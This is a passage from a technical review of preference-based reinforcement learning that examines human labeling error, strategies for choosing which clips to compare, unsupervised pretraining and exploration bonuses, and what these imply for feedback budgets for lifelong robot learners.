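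Wrong answers can do far more damage than the loss of information would suggest. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. It succeeded every time when trained with the true reward. When trained with an existing preference-based method, it succeeded 16 percent of the time with 10 percent wrong labels and only 2.3 percent of the time with 15 percent wrong labels. That increase in errors reduces the information in each comparison by about a quarter, but it cut the success rate by 86 percent. The formula describes a learner that makes the best possible use of unreliable answers, whereas a neural network may also fit the mistakes. Agents that started with a rough reward written by hand succeeded 99 percent of the time at the lower error rate and 46 percent at the higher one.

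These simulated faults are still in use. *B-Pref* applies them one at a time, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to raters who judge a single clip as good or bad. But the faults are guesses about how people make mistakes, and none covers a rater who has misunderstood the goal.

### Error rates and rating speed in recent studies

Researchers have recently checked the answers of two groups of raters, and both groups made more mistakes than the usual 10 percent. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 human labels per run for a simulated walking robot, with three runs for each of two ways of choosing pairs. Raters could skip unclear pairs. With pairs chosen by a common rule, they answered 53 percent, and 67 percent of those answers agreed with the true reward. With pairs chosen to look more distinct, they answered 63 percent, and 87 percent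 of those answers agreed.

If the disagreements were random mistakes, each pair shown to a rater carried 0.04 bits of information in the first case and 0.28 in the second. The experiment was small, and some of the disagreement may have come from raters who judged by posture while the true reward also measured other things.

Mu and colleagues also varied how much the two clips differed in true reward. On all three tasks, people skipped more pairs and made more mistakes as the difference shrank. Most simulations assume a fixed error rate, which is therefore too low for close pairs and too high for obvious ones.

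People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of written answers from a language model, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. If each choice has the same independent chance of error, 68 percent agreement implies an error rate of 20 percent. Some people may have actually changed their minds, and judging text is a different task from watching a robot. But a lifelong learner would depend on its raters for years, and their answers would change over that time, whatever the cause.

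Combining answers from several people is also difficult. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses perfect synthetic labels in its main experiments and crowd labels in a further test. It suggests that a crowd's answers may reflect several preferences, which may be hard to capture with its algorithms because they are designed for a single rater.

Experiments on stored recordings can hide the effect of bad labels. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, because agents trained on it can perform well even with wrong rewards. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses D4RL for its locomotion tests. If bad labels do little harm in those tests, similar scores with human and synthetic labels don't show that the human labels are nearly as good as the synthetic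 ones.

Rating speed has changed less than accuracy. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers each labeled 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes, which is under nine seconds per pair. One taught a simulated robot to run fast and the other taught it to move calmly, and the two gaits were visibly different. Cao and colleagues collected 400 comparisons from five volunteers. They showed the volunteers each clip's total reward, but only as a rough guide, because people do not judge clips by total reward alone.

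### The human cost of a synthetic budget

For a goal that a rater can check at a glance, doubling the number of synthetic labels gives a reasonable estimate of how many human comparisons are needed. Doubling covers the whole range that Christiano and colleagues measured on robots, their usual result on Atari, and the information lost at a 10 percent error rate. For example, 700 synthetic labels become 1,400 human comparisons, or about one to two hours of rating.

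When the clips are hard to tell apart, the learner needs more than twice as many comparisons. At a 20 percent error rate, it takes 3.6 comparisons to match the information in one perfect label. The raters in *CLARIFY* would have had to look at about four pairs to provide that much information with the better method of choosing pairs, and 23 with the worse one. These are minimums for a learner that uses its answers well, and the button-pressing results suggest that some existing methods would need more or would fail. Extra comparisons can't correct for a rater who consistently rewards the wrong thing.

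The allowance may also have to grow during training. If an agent's behavior becomes more uniform as it improves, random pairs of clips will look more alike, and raters will skip more of them and make more mistakes on the rest. A lifelong learner could then need more human time per bit later in training, when its remaining faults are hardest to see.

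## Choosing which clips to compare

A rater sees only a tiny part of what an agent does, so the system has to choose which clips to show. If it draws pairs at random, the reward model could have predicted many of the answers. If the reward model gives one clip a 99 percent chance of being better, an answer from a rater who errs 10 percent of the time provides only 0.025 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for a pair it rates as even. Skipping predictable pairs could save a large share of the comparisons, especially late in training, when the reward model can predict most answers.

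The rules that researchers have tested so far save much less than this suggests, and on some tasks they save nothing.

### The ideal question

People give feedback to get a better agent, so the ideal question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe this as maximizing the expected value of information. To work it out for a single pair of clips, the system would have to do the following:

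1. Suppose that the rater picks the first clip, refit the reward model to that answer, and retrain the policy on the new rewards.
2. Estimate how much better the new policy is than the current one.
3. Do the same for the case in which the rater picks the second clip.
4. Average the two improvements, giving more weight to the likelier answer.

It would then have to repeat this for every other pair. A thousand stored clips make 499,500 pairs, so choosing one question would take 999,000 training runs. The second step is also a problem because the system doesn't have the true reward, so it would have to measure the improvement with its own uncertain estimate.

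Instead of choosing among stored clips, the agent could try to behave in ways that produce informative ones, but this is no easier. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that finding the policy that maximizes a standard measure of information is intractable in general, even if the environment has a finite number of states and the system knows exactly how the environment works.

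Practical methods therefore look for questions whose answers are likely to change the reward model. Estimating this takes much less computation, but it ignores the effect on the agent, and a change to the reward model doesn't always help the agent.

### Four selection rules

The simplest method, and the usual baseline, is to pick pairs uniformly at random. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compare it with four rules that each start from a large random batch of pairs and keep a few:

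- **Disagreement.** The system trains several reward models on the same answers, starting from different random weights. Each one predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first clip, and the system keeps the pairs on which these predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, and later work often uses three models.
- **Entropy.** The system keeps the pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to one half. A single reward model is enough for this.
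- **Coverage.** The system ignores the predictions and spreads its questions over varied behavior. It adds pairs one at a time so that every pair in the batch is close to one of the chosen pairs.
- **Hybrid.** The system first narrows the batch to the most uncertain pairs, then applies the coverage rule to those.

Disagreement and entropy both measure uncertainty, but they can choose different questions. Suppose that three reward models give these predictions for two candidate pairs (the numbers are invented):

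| | Pair 1: A over B | Pair 2: C over D |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third model | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit |

The disagreement rule picks pair 1, and the entropy rule picks pair 2. On pair 1, two models predict A with high confidence while the third predicts B with low confidence, so the answer is evidence about which of them to correct. On pair 2, all three models predict close to even odds. The answer is useful if this is because they have learned nothing about such clips, but not if the clips are about equally good.

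If one of the three models is right and each is equally likely to be, the answer to pair 1 provides 0.24 bits of information about which one it is, compared with less than 0.01 bits for pair 2. Disagreement therefore seems the better rule here, although it requires three times as much computation for the reward models.

Neither rule would choose a pair for which all three models predicted 0.95, even if all three were wrong. Models trained on the same answers can easily make the same mistake, and an agent that finds behavior they all overrate can exploit it without a human being asked about it. Random sampling would sometimes pick such a pair.

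### Results against random choice

Disagreement sampling has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues noted that it worsened performance on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Ibarz and colleagues found little or no advantage over random choice in their Atari experiments, according to later papers that cite them.

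The best evidence for uncertainty-based rules comes from Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues compared random, disagreement and entropy sampling over ten runs each, and both uncertainty-based rules beat random sampling at teaching the robot to walk. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots, they did no better than random sampling. This may be because Quadruped's state takes 58 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for Walker and 17 for Cheetah, so a random set of questions is more likely to miss something important.

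The *B-Pref* experiments, also on Quadruped with ten runs per rule, gave the same result. Disagreement and entropy did best, while coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. This is only a partial replication, because the two papers share three authors and tested the rules with the same learning algorithm.

Lee and colleagues also tested the rules with their simulated rater that declares ties. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons, the uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better agents. So choosing comparisons that often end in ties can still be worthwhile. But this rater makes no mistakes on close pairs, where people make the most, so the gain might be smaller with human raters.

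The system also has to decide when to ask. *B-Pref* compared three schedules with the same total number of questions. One kept the number per session constant, another started with twice that number and decreased it over time, and the third started with half and increased it. In most environments, neither of the changing schedules had a large advantage. For a fixed training run, it seems to matter little whether the questions come early or late.

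### Questions about behavior the agent has abandoned

The rules above can waste questions on clips that no longer matter to the agent. PEBBLE and most later methods are off-policy, which means the agent keeps learning from stored experience, including that of earlier versions of its policy. The clips shown to people come from the same store. A clip of a robot flailing on its back may be highly informative for the reward model, but the answer does little to help a robot that already walks.

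Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it on a simple task. An agent had to learn to cross a square from one corner region to the opposite corner using only eight comparisons of five-step clips. Random and disagreement sampling mostly chose clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much better when the system chose clips only from recent behavior.

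They found the same pattern in Walker and Cheetah when they calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each clip shown to the rater. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's clips.

An error bound helps explain why recent clips are more useful. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over the steps that the current policy takes. The agent's estimate of that policy's value is then wrong by at most

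ε / (1 − γ) + α

on average over the same steps, where γ is the discount factor and α is the error the agent makes in estimating value from the learned reward. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100ε + α. Reward errors in places that the policy never visits don't appear in the formula at all.

Hu and colleagues offer this bound as an intuition. It covers only the agent's estimate for what it already does, but to improve, the agent must also judge actions it rarely takes. If the learned reward is badly wrong for those actions, the agent may change its behavior for the worse. It would then start producing clips of the new behavior, so people could correct the error if they were still answering questions.

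The remedy is to ask only about recent behavior. In most tasks, Hu and colleagues cut the pool of clips from the latest 100 trajectories (continuous runs of behavior) to the latest 10, and chose clips from it at random. They used a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. When they drew 20 or 50 percent of the questions from all stored behavior, performance on the locomotion tasks fell. A very small pool can also be a problem, because the two clips in a pair are more likely to look alike.

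Their full method also makes recent experience half of what the agent learns from at each update, and it cuts each labeled pair into many shorter pairs. The table compares the full method to PEBBLE with disagreement sampling. All the labels were synthetic, and each score is an average over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Full method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
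| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

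On Walker, the full method did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. On Cheetah, 60 comparisons were about as good as PEBBLE's 100 or 140, and on Quadruped, 600 were about as good as 1,000. These are savings of roughly 40 to 60 percent. There was no such saving on Humanoid, where the full method scored 79 with 5,000 comparisons and PEBBLE scored 385 with 10,000. On three robot-arm tasks, success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

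Selection accounts for some of this gain. In a separate test on Walker and Cheetah, Hu and colleagues added the rule about recent clips to PEBBLE without the other two changes, and scores still improved considerably. *PEBBLE* had found no added benefit from measuring uncertainty on the same two robots. For simple locomotion, asking about current behavior seems to matter more than asking questions whose answers are uncertain.

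Hu and colleagues suggest that misalignment explains why elaborate selection rules so often fail to beat random choice. It can only partly explain this, because random choice from the same store also picks many outdated clips. It also can't explain why disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks in 2017, because Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behavior. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods don't have the problem.

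The gain has also failed to carry over to some other tasks. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the full method on six robot-arm tasks, where it succeeded 53 percent of the time on average, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80 percent against 42) and much worse at closing a window (26 percent against 60). Ni and colleagues were comparing it with their own competing method, but they kept the original settings for the network and the learning algorithm.

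### Pairs that people can tell apart

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair because hardly anything happens in either clip. Ni and colleagues designed a rule to avoid such pairs and to favor clips that a person could easily compare. It works in three steps:

1. The system draws random pairs of clips and measures how far the robot's hand spreads out over different positions in each clip. A hand that stays in one place gets a low score.
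2. It keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the most movement.
3. For each remaining clip, it finds the main direction of the hand's movement, and it shows the rater the pairs whose directions are least alike.

They combined this rule with a bonus that encourages the agent to explore places that appear often in the clips the rater has judged, but that the agent has seldom visited. They added the combination to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model by checking how well the agent's value estimates fit the rater's answers. Each agent learned from 250 or 1,000 synthetic labels, depending on the task. The scores below are average success rates on the six robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task:

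| Base method | Without SENIOR | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 97% |

Ni and colleagues tested two of the tasks with different feedback budgets and reported that feedback efficiency improved by a factor of four or more. On a door-lock task, for example, MRN with SENIOR succeeded nearly every time with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

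Some of these large gains come from the exploration bonus. When tested separately, the selection rule and the bonus each improved on MRN. Selection accounted for most of the improvement on the door lock task, and the bonus mattered more for pressing a handle.

The experiments also don't test whether the rule makes clips easier to judge, which is the main reason for using it. The comparisons were made by a program that reads the true reward, and it can compare two nearly identical clips as easily as two very different ones, so the improvement can't have come from easier judgments. It more likely came from choosing clips with a lot of movement, which contain more of the task. If so, the rule could hurt performance on a task that requires the robot to hold still.

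The human labels in *CLARIFY* are better evidence on ease of judgment, since the more distinct pairs gave about seven times as much information per pair shown. The test was small, but it suggests that a selection rule could affect the rater more than it affects the reward model.

### Experimental design

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics that studies how to choose a set of measurements that reveals as much as possible about unknown quantities. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues applied it to comparisons. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the behavior, such as speed and height, and that only the weights are unknown.

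For each pair, let x be the difference between the two clips' features. The system keeps a matrix V, which starts with small positive numbers on its diagonal, and adds xxᵀ to it for every question, so V records which differences the questions have covered. The system chooses the pair that would increase the determinant of V the most.

Suppose earlier questions mostly compared clips that differed in speed, so that V has 10 in the position for speed, 2 in the position for height, and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 20. A new pair that differs by 1 in speed would raise it to 22, while a pair that differs by 1 in height would raise it to 30. The system therefore chooses the pair that differs in height.

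This also favors pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain, much as disagreement sampling does. But V changes as soon as the system chooses a pair, before anyone answers, which makes similar pairs less attractive. Disagreement sampling takes the highest-scoring pairs all at once, so it can fill a session with near-duplicates. Finding the best set of pairs is still too hard, but picking them one at a time guarantees at least 63 percent of the maximum information gain, measured by the logarithm of the determinant.

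The system waits until it has collected enough new behavior to be worth asking about, then chooses a batch of questions. It stops adding questions once the chosen ones provide as much information as asking about every collected pair would. Several raters can answer the batch at the same time, which would be useful for an agent that can't stop and wait after each question.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a single task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The baseline, their own algorithm without the design step, used at most 150 synthetic labels. Over ten runs, all versions did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version with the design step did best and used significantly fewer comparisons.

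This experiment isolates the effect of selection better than those in *SENIOR*, because one of the baselines differed only in the design step. But balancing a pole is easy and needed few comparisons to begin with. The method also needs someone to supply the right features. A reward model that learns from images has to discover them itself, and the mathematical guarantees don't cover that.

### Bayesian selection for a language model

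An ensemble of reward models takes a lot of computation when each one is a large network. Cercola and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model by measuring how much worse it fits the rater's answers when they slightly change the weights in its last layer. The less the fit worsens when a weight changes, the more uncertain that weight is. They use this to build a probability distribution over possible weights, a technique called the Laplace approximation.

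To choose a question, the system draws one plausible set of weights from the distribution and finds the answer that scores highest under it. It then pairs that answer with either another strong answer, which helps settle which of the good answers is best, or the answer for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix of these two options.

They tested this on a small language model with 70 million parameters, against a baseline that compared two randomly chosen answers. Another AI model supplied the labels in place of people. They measured how often the reward model predicted the preferred answer on new prompts:

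| Comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | Best selection setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The paper describes the second result as a 14 percent improvement, but its figures show a gain of 8.6 percentage points, or about 16 percent relative to the baseline. The true effect may be smaller. The larger test was a single run, and the baseline did slightly worse with 2.5 times as many comparisons, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The reported gains are also for the best of five settings in each test, and the weakest setting gained only 1.6 points in the first test and 3.8 in the second.

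Cercola and colleagues did not measure how well the resulting language model behaved. This matters because Hu and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better agent.

They also searched for the lowest point of a mathematical test function using comparisons alone. In two dimensions, their method ended with 44 percent less error than preferential Bayesian optimization, an older technique for learning from comparisons. Both methods select their questions, so the result doesn't measure how much this improves on choosing them at random.

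### Selection's share of the saving

These experiments don't give a single figure for how much of the total reduction in feedback comes from clip selection, because the share depends on the task and the largest reductions come from methods that change several things at once. Uncertainty-based selection accounts for some of the reduction in *PEBBLE* on Quadruped but none on Walker and Cheetah, where the reduction must come from other parts of the method, such as exploration before the first question. Choosing recent clips explains part of the 40 to 60 percent reduction that Hu and colleagues achieved on three robots, and choosing distinct clips explains part of the fourfold improvement in *SENIOR*.

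For a rough budget, it seems reasonable to assume that selection saves between none and half of the comparisons. Half is generous, because selection would have to account for nearly all of the saving that Hu and colleagues measured. The range could be too low for human raters if distinct pairs help them as much as the small *CLARIFY* test suggests.

A lifelong learner would gain more from asking about recent behavior, because more and more of its stored experience would be out of date. If it had stored 10,000 trajectories and the system picked clips from all of them at random, only one clip in a thousand would come from the latest ten. But a system that asks only about the latest behavior never rechecks the reward model on situations the agent rarely meets. A household robot that works outdoors only in winter would start each winter with a reward model that nobody had checked on outdoor work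 for most of a year. The experiments with recent clips all ended too soon to show how much this would matter.

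## Unsupervised pretraining and reuse of past experience

A reinforcement learner begins by acting at random. A four-legged robot at this stage twitches and falls over, and a rater comparing two clips of it has little reason to prefer either. In the 2017 Atari runs, the first 500 of the 5,500 comparisons per game used clips of an untrained agent.

PEBBLE, the 2021 method that later work uses as a baseline, reduces this waste by having the agent explore on its own before anyone rates it and keep learning from old experience as the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues had used recordings of an expert to address the same problem, but Lee and colleagues, who developed PEBBLE, wanted to avoid these because good recordings are hard to get.

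### Exploring before the first question

During pretraining, the agent has no information about the task. Its reward at each step depends only on how far its current state s is from the states it has already stored:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest stored state, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between two states, each a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. If the agent has rarely visited similar states, the distance is large and so is the reward. Each return visit adds stored states nearby, so the reward falls and the agent has to look elsewhere. If the distance shrinks from 2 to 0.5, for example, the reward drops from 0.69 to −0.69. PEBBLE also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep the scale steady.

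The formula comes from a method for estimating entropy, which here measures how widely the agent's states are spread. Calculating entropy exactly would require the probability of every state, which the agent doesn't know. But states are far apart where the probability is low, so the method uses the distances between states instead. It adds up the logarithms of these distances to get an estimate that rises and falls with the entropy.

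Pretraining lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, and takes no human time. By the end, the agent has a policy that produces varied movements, as well as a store of experience from which the system can choose its first questions.

### Relabeling stored experience

PEBBLE then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks pairs of clips from the stored experience, and a rater compares them.
2. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.
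3. The updated reward model recalculates the reward for every stored step.
4. The agent practices on the stored steps and adds new ones. In the locomotion tests, it did this for 20,000 steps before the next round of questions.

The third step is relabeling. A stored transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The first three record what happened, so they stay correct, but the reward is only an estimate from an earlier reward model. Suppose an early model gives 0.6 to a transition in which the robot throws itself forward, and a later one gives it −0.2 (the numbers are invented). Without relabeling, the agent would keep learning from the 0.6 instead of the −0.2.

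Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which never reuse old experience. These algorithms need much more practice, and Lee and colleagues argue that they therefore need more feedback too. This is probably because people can only compare what the agent does, so if it improves slowly, more of the questions are about poor behavior.

Relabeling also turns the pretraining experience into training data for the task, because it replaces the exploration rewards with the reward model's estimates. An on-policy agent keeps only the pretrained policy and discards the experience.

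Relabeling applies the reward model's mistakes to all stored experience, including old behavior that nobody checks if raters see only recent clips.

### Savings on locomotion and robot-arm tasks

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with synthetic labels on three locomotion tasks: Cheetah running, Walker walking and Quadruped walking. They gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. They rebuilt the older method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and gave it 1,400 or 2,100. They ran each setup ten times.

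With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The older method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more feedback. This suggests that PEBBLE needs at least a third fewer comparisons than the older method to match its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. The full reduction is unknown because the older method never reached its target. The target scores also differ because the two methods use different underlying algorithms.

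To separate the effects of relabeling and pretraining, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons. Relabeling alone improved performance significantly. Adding pretraining made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final score. The paper reports these results only as curves for one robot, so they don't provide a reliable percentage for either technique's effect. Pretraining also improved the older method on Quadruped and Walker.

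*B-Pref* compared PEBBLE with the older method, giving both pretraining and the same rule for choosing clips. The older method explored for 32,000 steps and PEBBLE for only 10,000, but PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and by a large margin on robot-arm tasks. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from off-policy learning, which relabeling makes more stable, rather than from pretraining.

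These tests could still underestimate the value of pretraining for human raters, because a program can compare two clips of a twitching robot without error, while a person may have to guess. Ni and colleagues point out that clips with no apparent movement may lead to incorrect labels.

The robot-arm budgets were much larger than the locomotion budgets. In the original PEBBLE experiments, four robot-arm tasks had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons, and the other two, sweeping an object and opening a drawer, had 25,000 or 50,000. PEBBLE matched the performance of training with the true reward on all six tasks. But even with a method that saves feedback, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours at three to five seconds each.

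### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

Lee and colleagues also rated clips themselves to teach behaviors that the standard rewards did not produce:

| Robot | Behavior | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Swinging a pole | 50 |
| Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| Walker | Walking on both legs | 200 |

Each took at most an hour of human time. Walker needed the extra teaching because an agent trained on the benchmark's reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. The raters could also teach variations of a behavior, such as waving a different leg.

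Hopper's backflip took 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 in 2021, so it is tempting to conclude that PEBBLE cuts the feedback needed by 94 percent. But the two results are not comparable:

- The 2021 Hopper comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks first published in 2018, so the robot and its surroundings had changed.
- The 2017 robot learned to land upright and repeat the flip. Lee and colleagues report only that theirs performed a backflip.
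- In both cases, the researchers gave the feedback themselves.
- There is no common score for a backflip.
- Neither number is a measured minimum. The 2017 robot might have managed with fewer than 900.

The learning algorithm, the pretraining and the rule for choosing clips had also changed, so even a fair comparison could not show which of them produced the reduction. A label count also means little without a fixed standard of success. In 2025, for example, Kompatscher and colleagues used 1,032 labels to teach Hopper a double backflip. The locomotion tests are a better guide for estimating how much feedback is needed, and they support a reduction of at least a third, but nothing close to 94 percent.

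### Exploring where the reward model is uncertain

PEBBLE stops rewarding exploration once the comparisons begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RUNE that continues to reward it, but directs the agent toward behavior the reward model is unsure about. Like disagreement sampling, it uses three reward models, and it gives the agent a reward of

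r = m + β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ σ

where m is the average of the three estimates for a step, σ is their standard deviation, t is the number of training steps so far, and ρ sets how quickly the bonus fades. If the models estimate 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then m is 0.5 and σ is 0.24. With the paper's starting weight, β₀ = 0.05, the agent gets a bonus of 0.012. If all three estimate 0.5, it gets no bonus. The idea is that the agent will produce clips of the uncertain behavior, and raters' answers will then settle the disagreement.

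Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on six robot-arm tasks with PEBBLE and on a seventh, pressing a button, with an on-policy method. All the labels were synthetic, and each success rate is an average over five runs:

| Task | Full budget | No bonus, full budget | No bonus, half budget | Bonus, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep object | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
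| Unlock door | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Open door | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Close door | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Close window | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Press button | 20,000 | 46% | 35% | 51% |

On every task, agents with the bonus and half the comparisons did at least as well as agents with the full budget and no bonus. The bonus therefore seems to save at least half the comparisons, but some of the differences depend on a single run. For closing the door, the 80 percent average has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what five runs would give if four always succeeded and one always failed. On three tasks, halving the budget without the bonus lowered performance by 4 points or less, so the full budget was probably larger than necessary. Liang and colleagues also tried three values of ρ and reported the best results.

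PEBBLE without the bonus opened the drawer 94 percent of the time with 5,000 comparisons, although the original experiments allowed 25,000 or 50,000. The clips were 50 steps long instead of 10, which may explain part of the difference. A change in settings can apparently affect the number of comparisons needed more than a new method does.

The advantage was smaller when Ni and colleagues tested RUNE on six tasks with 250 or 1,000 comparisons. RUNE succeeded 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent for PEBBLE. It did much better at opening a window (60 percent against 20) and much worse at turning a door lock (54 against 82). A map of the states RUNE visited on the lock task shows no clear concentration around the lock, and Ni and colleagues conclude that RUNE favors uncertain states even if they are irrelevant to the task. They were promoting a rival method, but the map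 is consistent with RUNE's poor result on the lock task.

The fading bonus would be a problem for a lifelong learner, because even at the slowest of the three rates its weight halves about every 69,000 steps, or 77 minutes at 15 steps per second, and would be negligible by the end of the first day. A constant weight might work better, because the three models would tend to disagree again in unfamiliar situations. But if nobody answered questions about those situations, the disagreement could persist and the bonus would keep drawing the agent back to them.

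### Starting from skills or a model of the world

Some recent methods skip the separate phase of free exploration. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent learns this model from scratch, along with the reward model. To choose an action, it uses the world model to simulate many sequences of actions. It picks the sequence with the best combination of predicted reward and uncertainty, carries out the first action, and then plans again.

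They tested the method on ten robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels. Success rates averaged 76 percent over the course of training, compared with 61 percent for RUNE. Because the average includes the early part of training, an agent scores higher if it learns sooner, so these figures can't be compared with the final success rates above. To find out what made the difference, Nabail and colleagues removed parts of the method:

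| Version | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about long-term value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about what actions will do | 69.8% |
| No special rule for choosing clips | 69.3% |
| None of these four parts | 62.6% |

Removing the kind of bonus RUNE uses made little difference when the agent kept its other bonuses. Learning how the environment works seems to have helped more than seeking out behavior with an uncertain reward, although these versions had only five runs per task and the results varied widely. The agent plans this way only while comparisons are still available, then switches to an ordinary learned policy.

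A world model could also come from earlier experience. Nabail and colleagues describe a 2023 method, MoP-RL, that trains the model on human demonstrations before reward learning begins. This could make the first clips more useful, but someone has to provide the demonstrations.

An agent can also learn distinct skills, such as walking in different directions, without a task reward. According to *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), methods of this kind ignore the context in which the agent acts. In the paper's method, the agent learns skills and human preferences together, which reduces the need for a pretraining phase. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) still uses the original form of pretraining to give a flight policy varied behavior before a reward model exists to guide it.

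None of these methods starts from a robot foundation model, a large network trained on data from many robots and tasks. Such a model might already reach for objects and walk without falling, so raters could compare meaningful behaviors from the start. How many comparisons this would save is unknown, and it can't be inferred from these experiments because their agents began with much less skill.

### Large and dangerous environments

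Free exploration gets harder as the number of possible states grows. Suppose each number in a state can take ten distinguishable values. Four numbers then give 10,000 possible states, and an agent could in principle visit them all during PEBBLE's pretraining. Quadruped's state has more than 50 numbers, which give more than 10⁵⁰ possible states.

Pretraining still helped Quadruped, probably because a robot alone on a flat surface can hardly reach new states without learning to move its legs. But many of the new states a robot could reach in a house are useless. It could earn exploration rewards by arranging the same cushions in thousands of ways and never learn to wash a plate.

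Distance is also a poor measure of novelty for camera images. Leaves moving outside a window may make every image differ from the stored ones, even though the robot has learned nothing. *B-Pref* leaves out images because learning to interpret them raises separate problems. Most of the evidence for pretraining here comes from agents that receive their body's positions and speeds as numbers.

The amount of stored experience would matter too. When Liang and colleagues used distances between states as a bonus throughout training, they compared each state with a random sample of only 512 stored states because the store was so large. A sample that small can make a familiar state look new. Relabeling also takes longer as the store grows. At 15 steps per second, an agent would collect about 470 million steps in a year, and PEBBLE would recalculate all of their rewards after every update to its reward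 model. It seems the system could avoid this work by waiting to calculate each reward until the agent is about to learn from that step.

The danger of free exploration is harder to avoid. A robot that has never knocked a pan of hot oil off a stove would reach new states by doing so, and it has no information about what people would object to until a person makes the first comparison. Nabail and colleagues note that gathering experience by trial and error can be impractical in high-risk environments.

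The agent can explore in a simulator instead, but what it learns there may not work in reality. Ni and colleagues trained agents in simulation to open and close a door and a box, then ran the best policy from each method 20 times per task on a real robot arm. PEBBLE's average success rate fell from 80 percent in simulation to 34 percent on the real arm, and RUNE's fell from 85 to 44. Their own method's rate fell less, from 98 to 84.

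Human feedback during exploration could steer an agent away from some dangers, as in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, but people would again have to rate early, clumsy behavior. A lifelong learner could face this tradeoff each time it entered an unfamiliar kind of place, because initial pretraining can't cover situations nobody thought to simulate.

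## Getting more training signal from each label

PEBBLE, the common baseline, trains its reward model only on the pairs of clips that people have labeled, a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of stored clips. Later methods try to learn more from the same labels. Some also train the reward model on unlabeled clips, some derive several ordered pairs from one label, and some keep the reward model from overfitting to a few labels.

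Only rankings collect more information from the rater. The other methods add assumptions about what the rater would have said, so how many labels they save depends on whether those assumptions hold.

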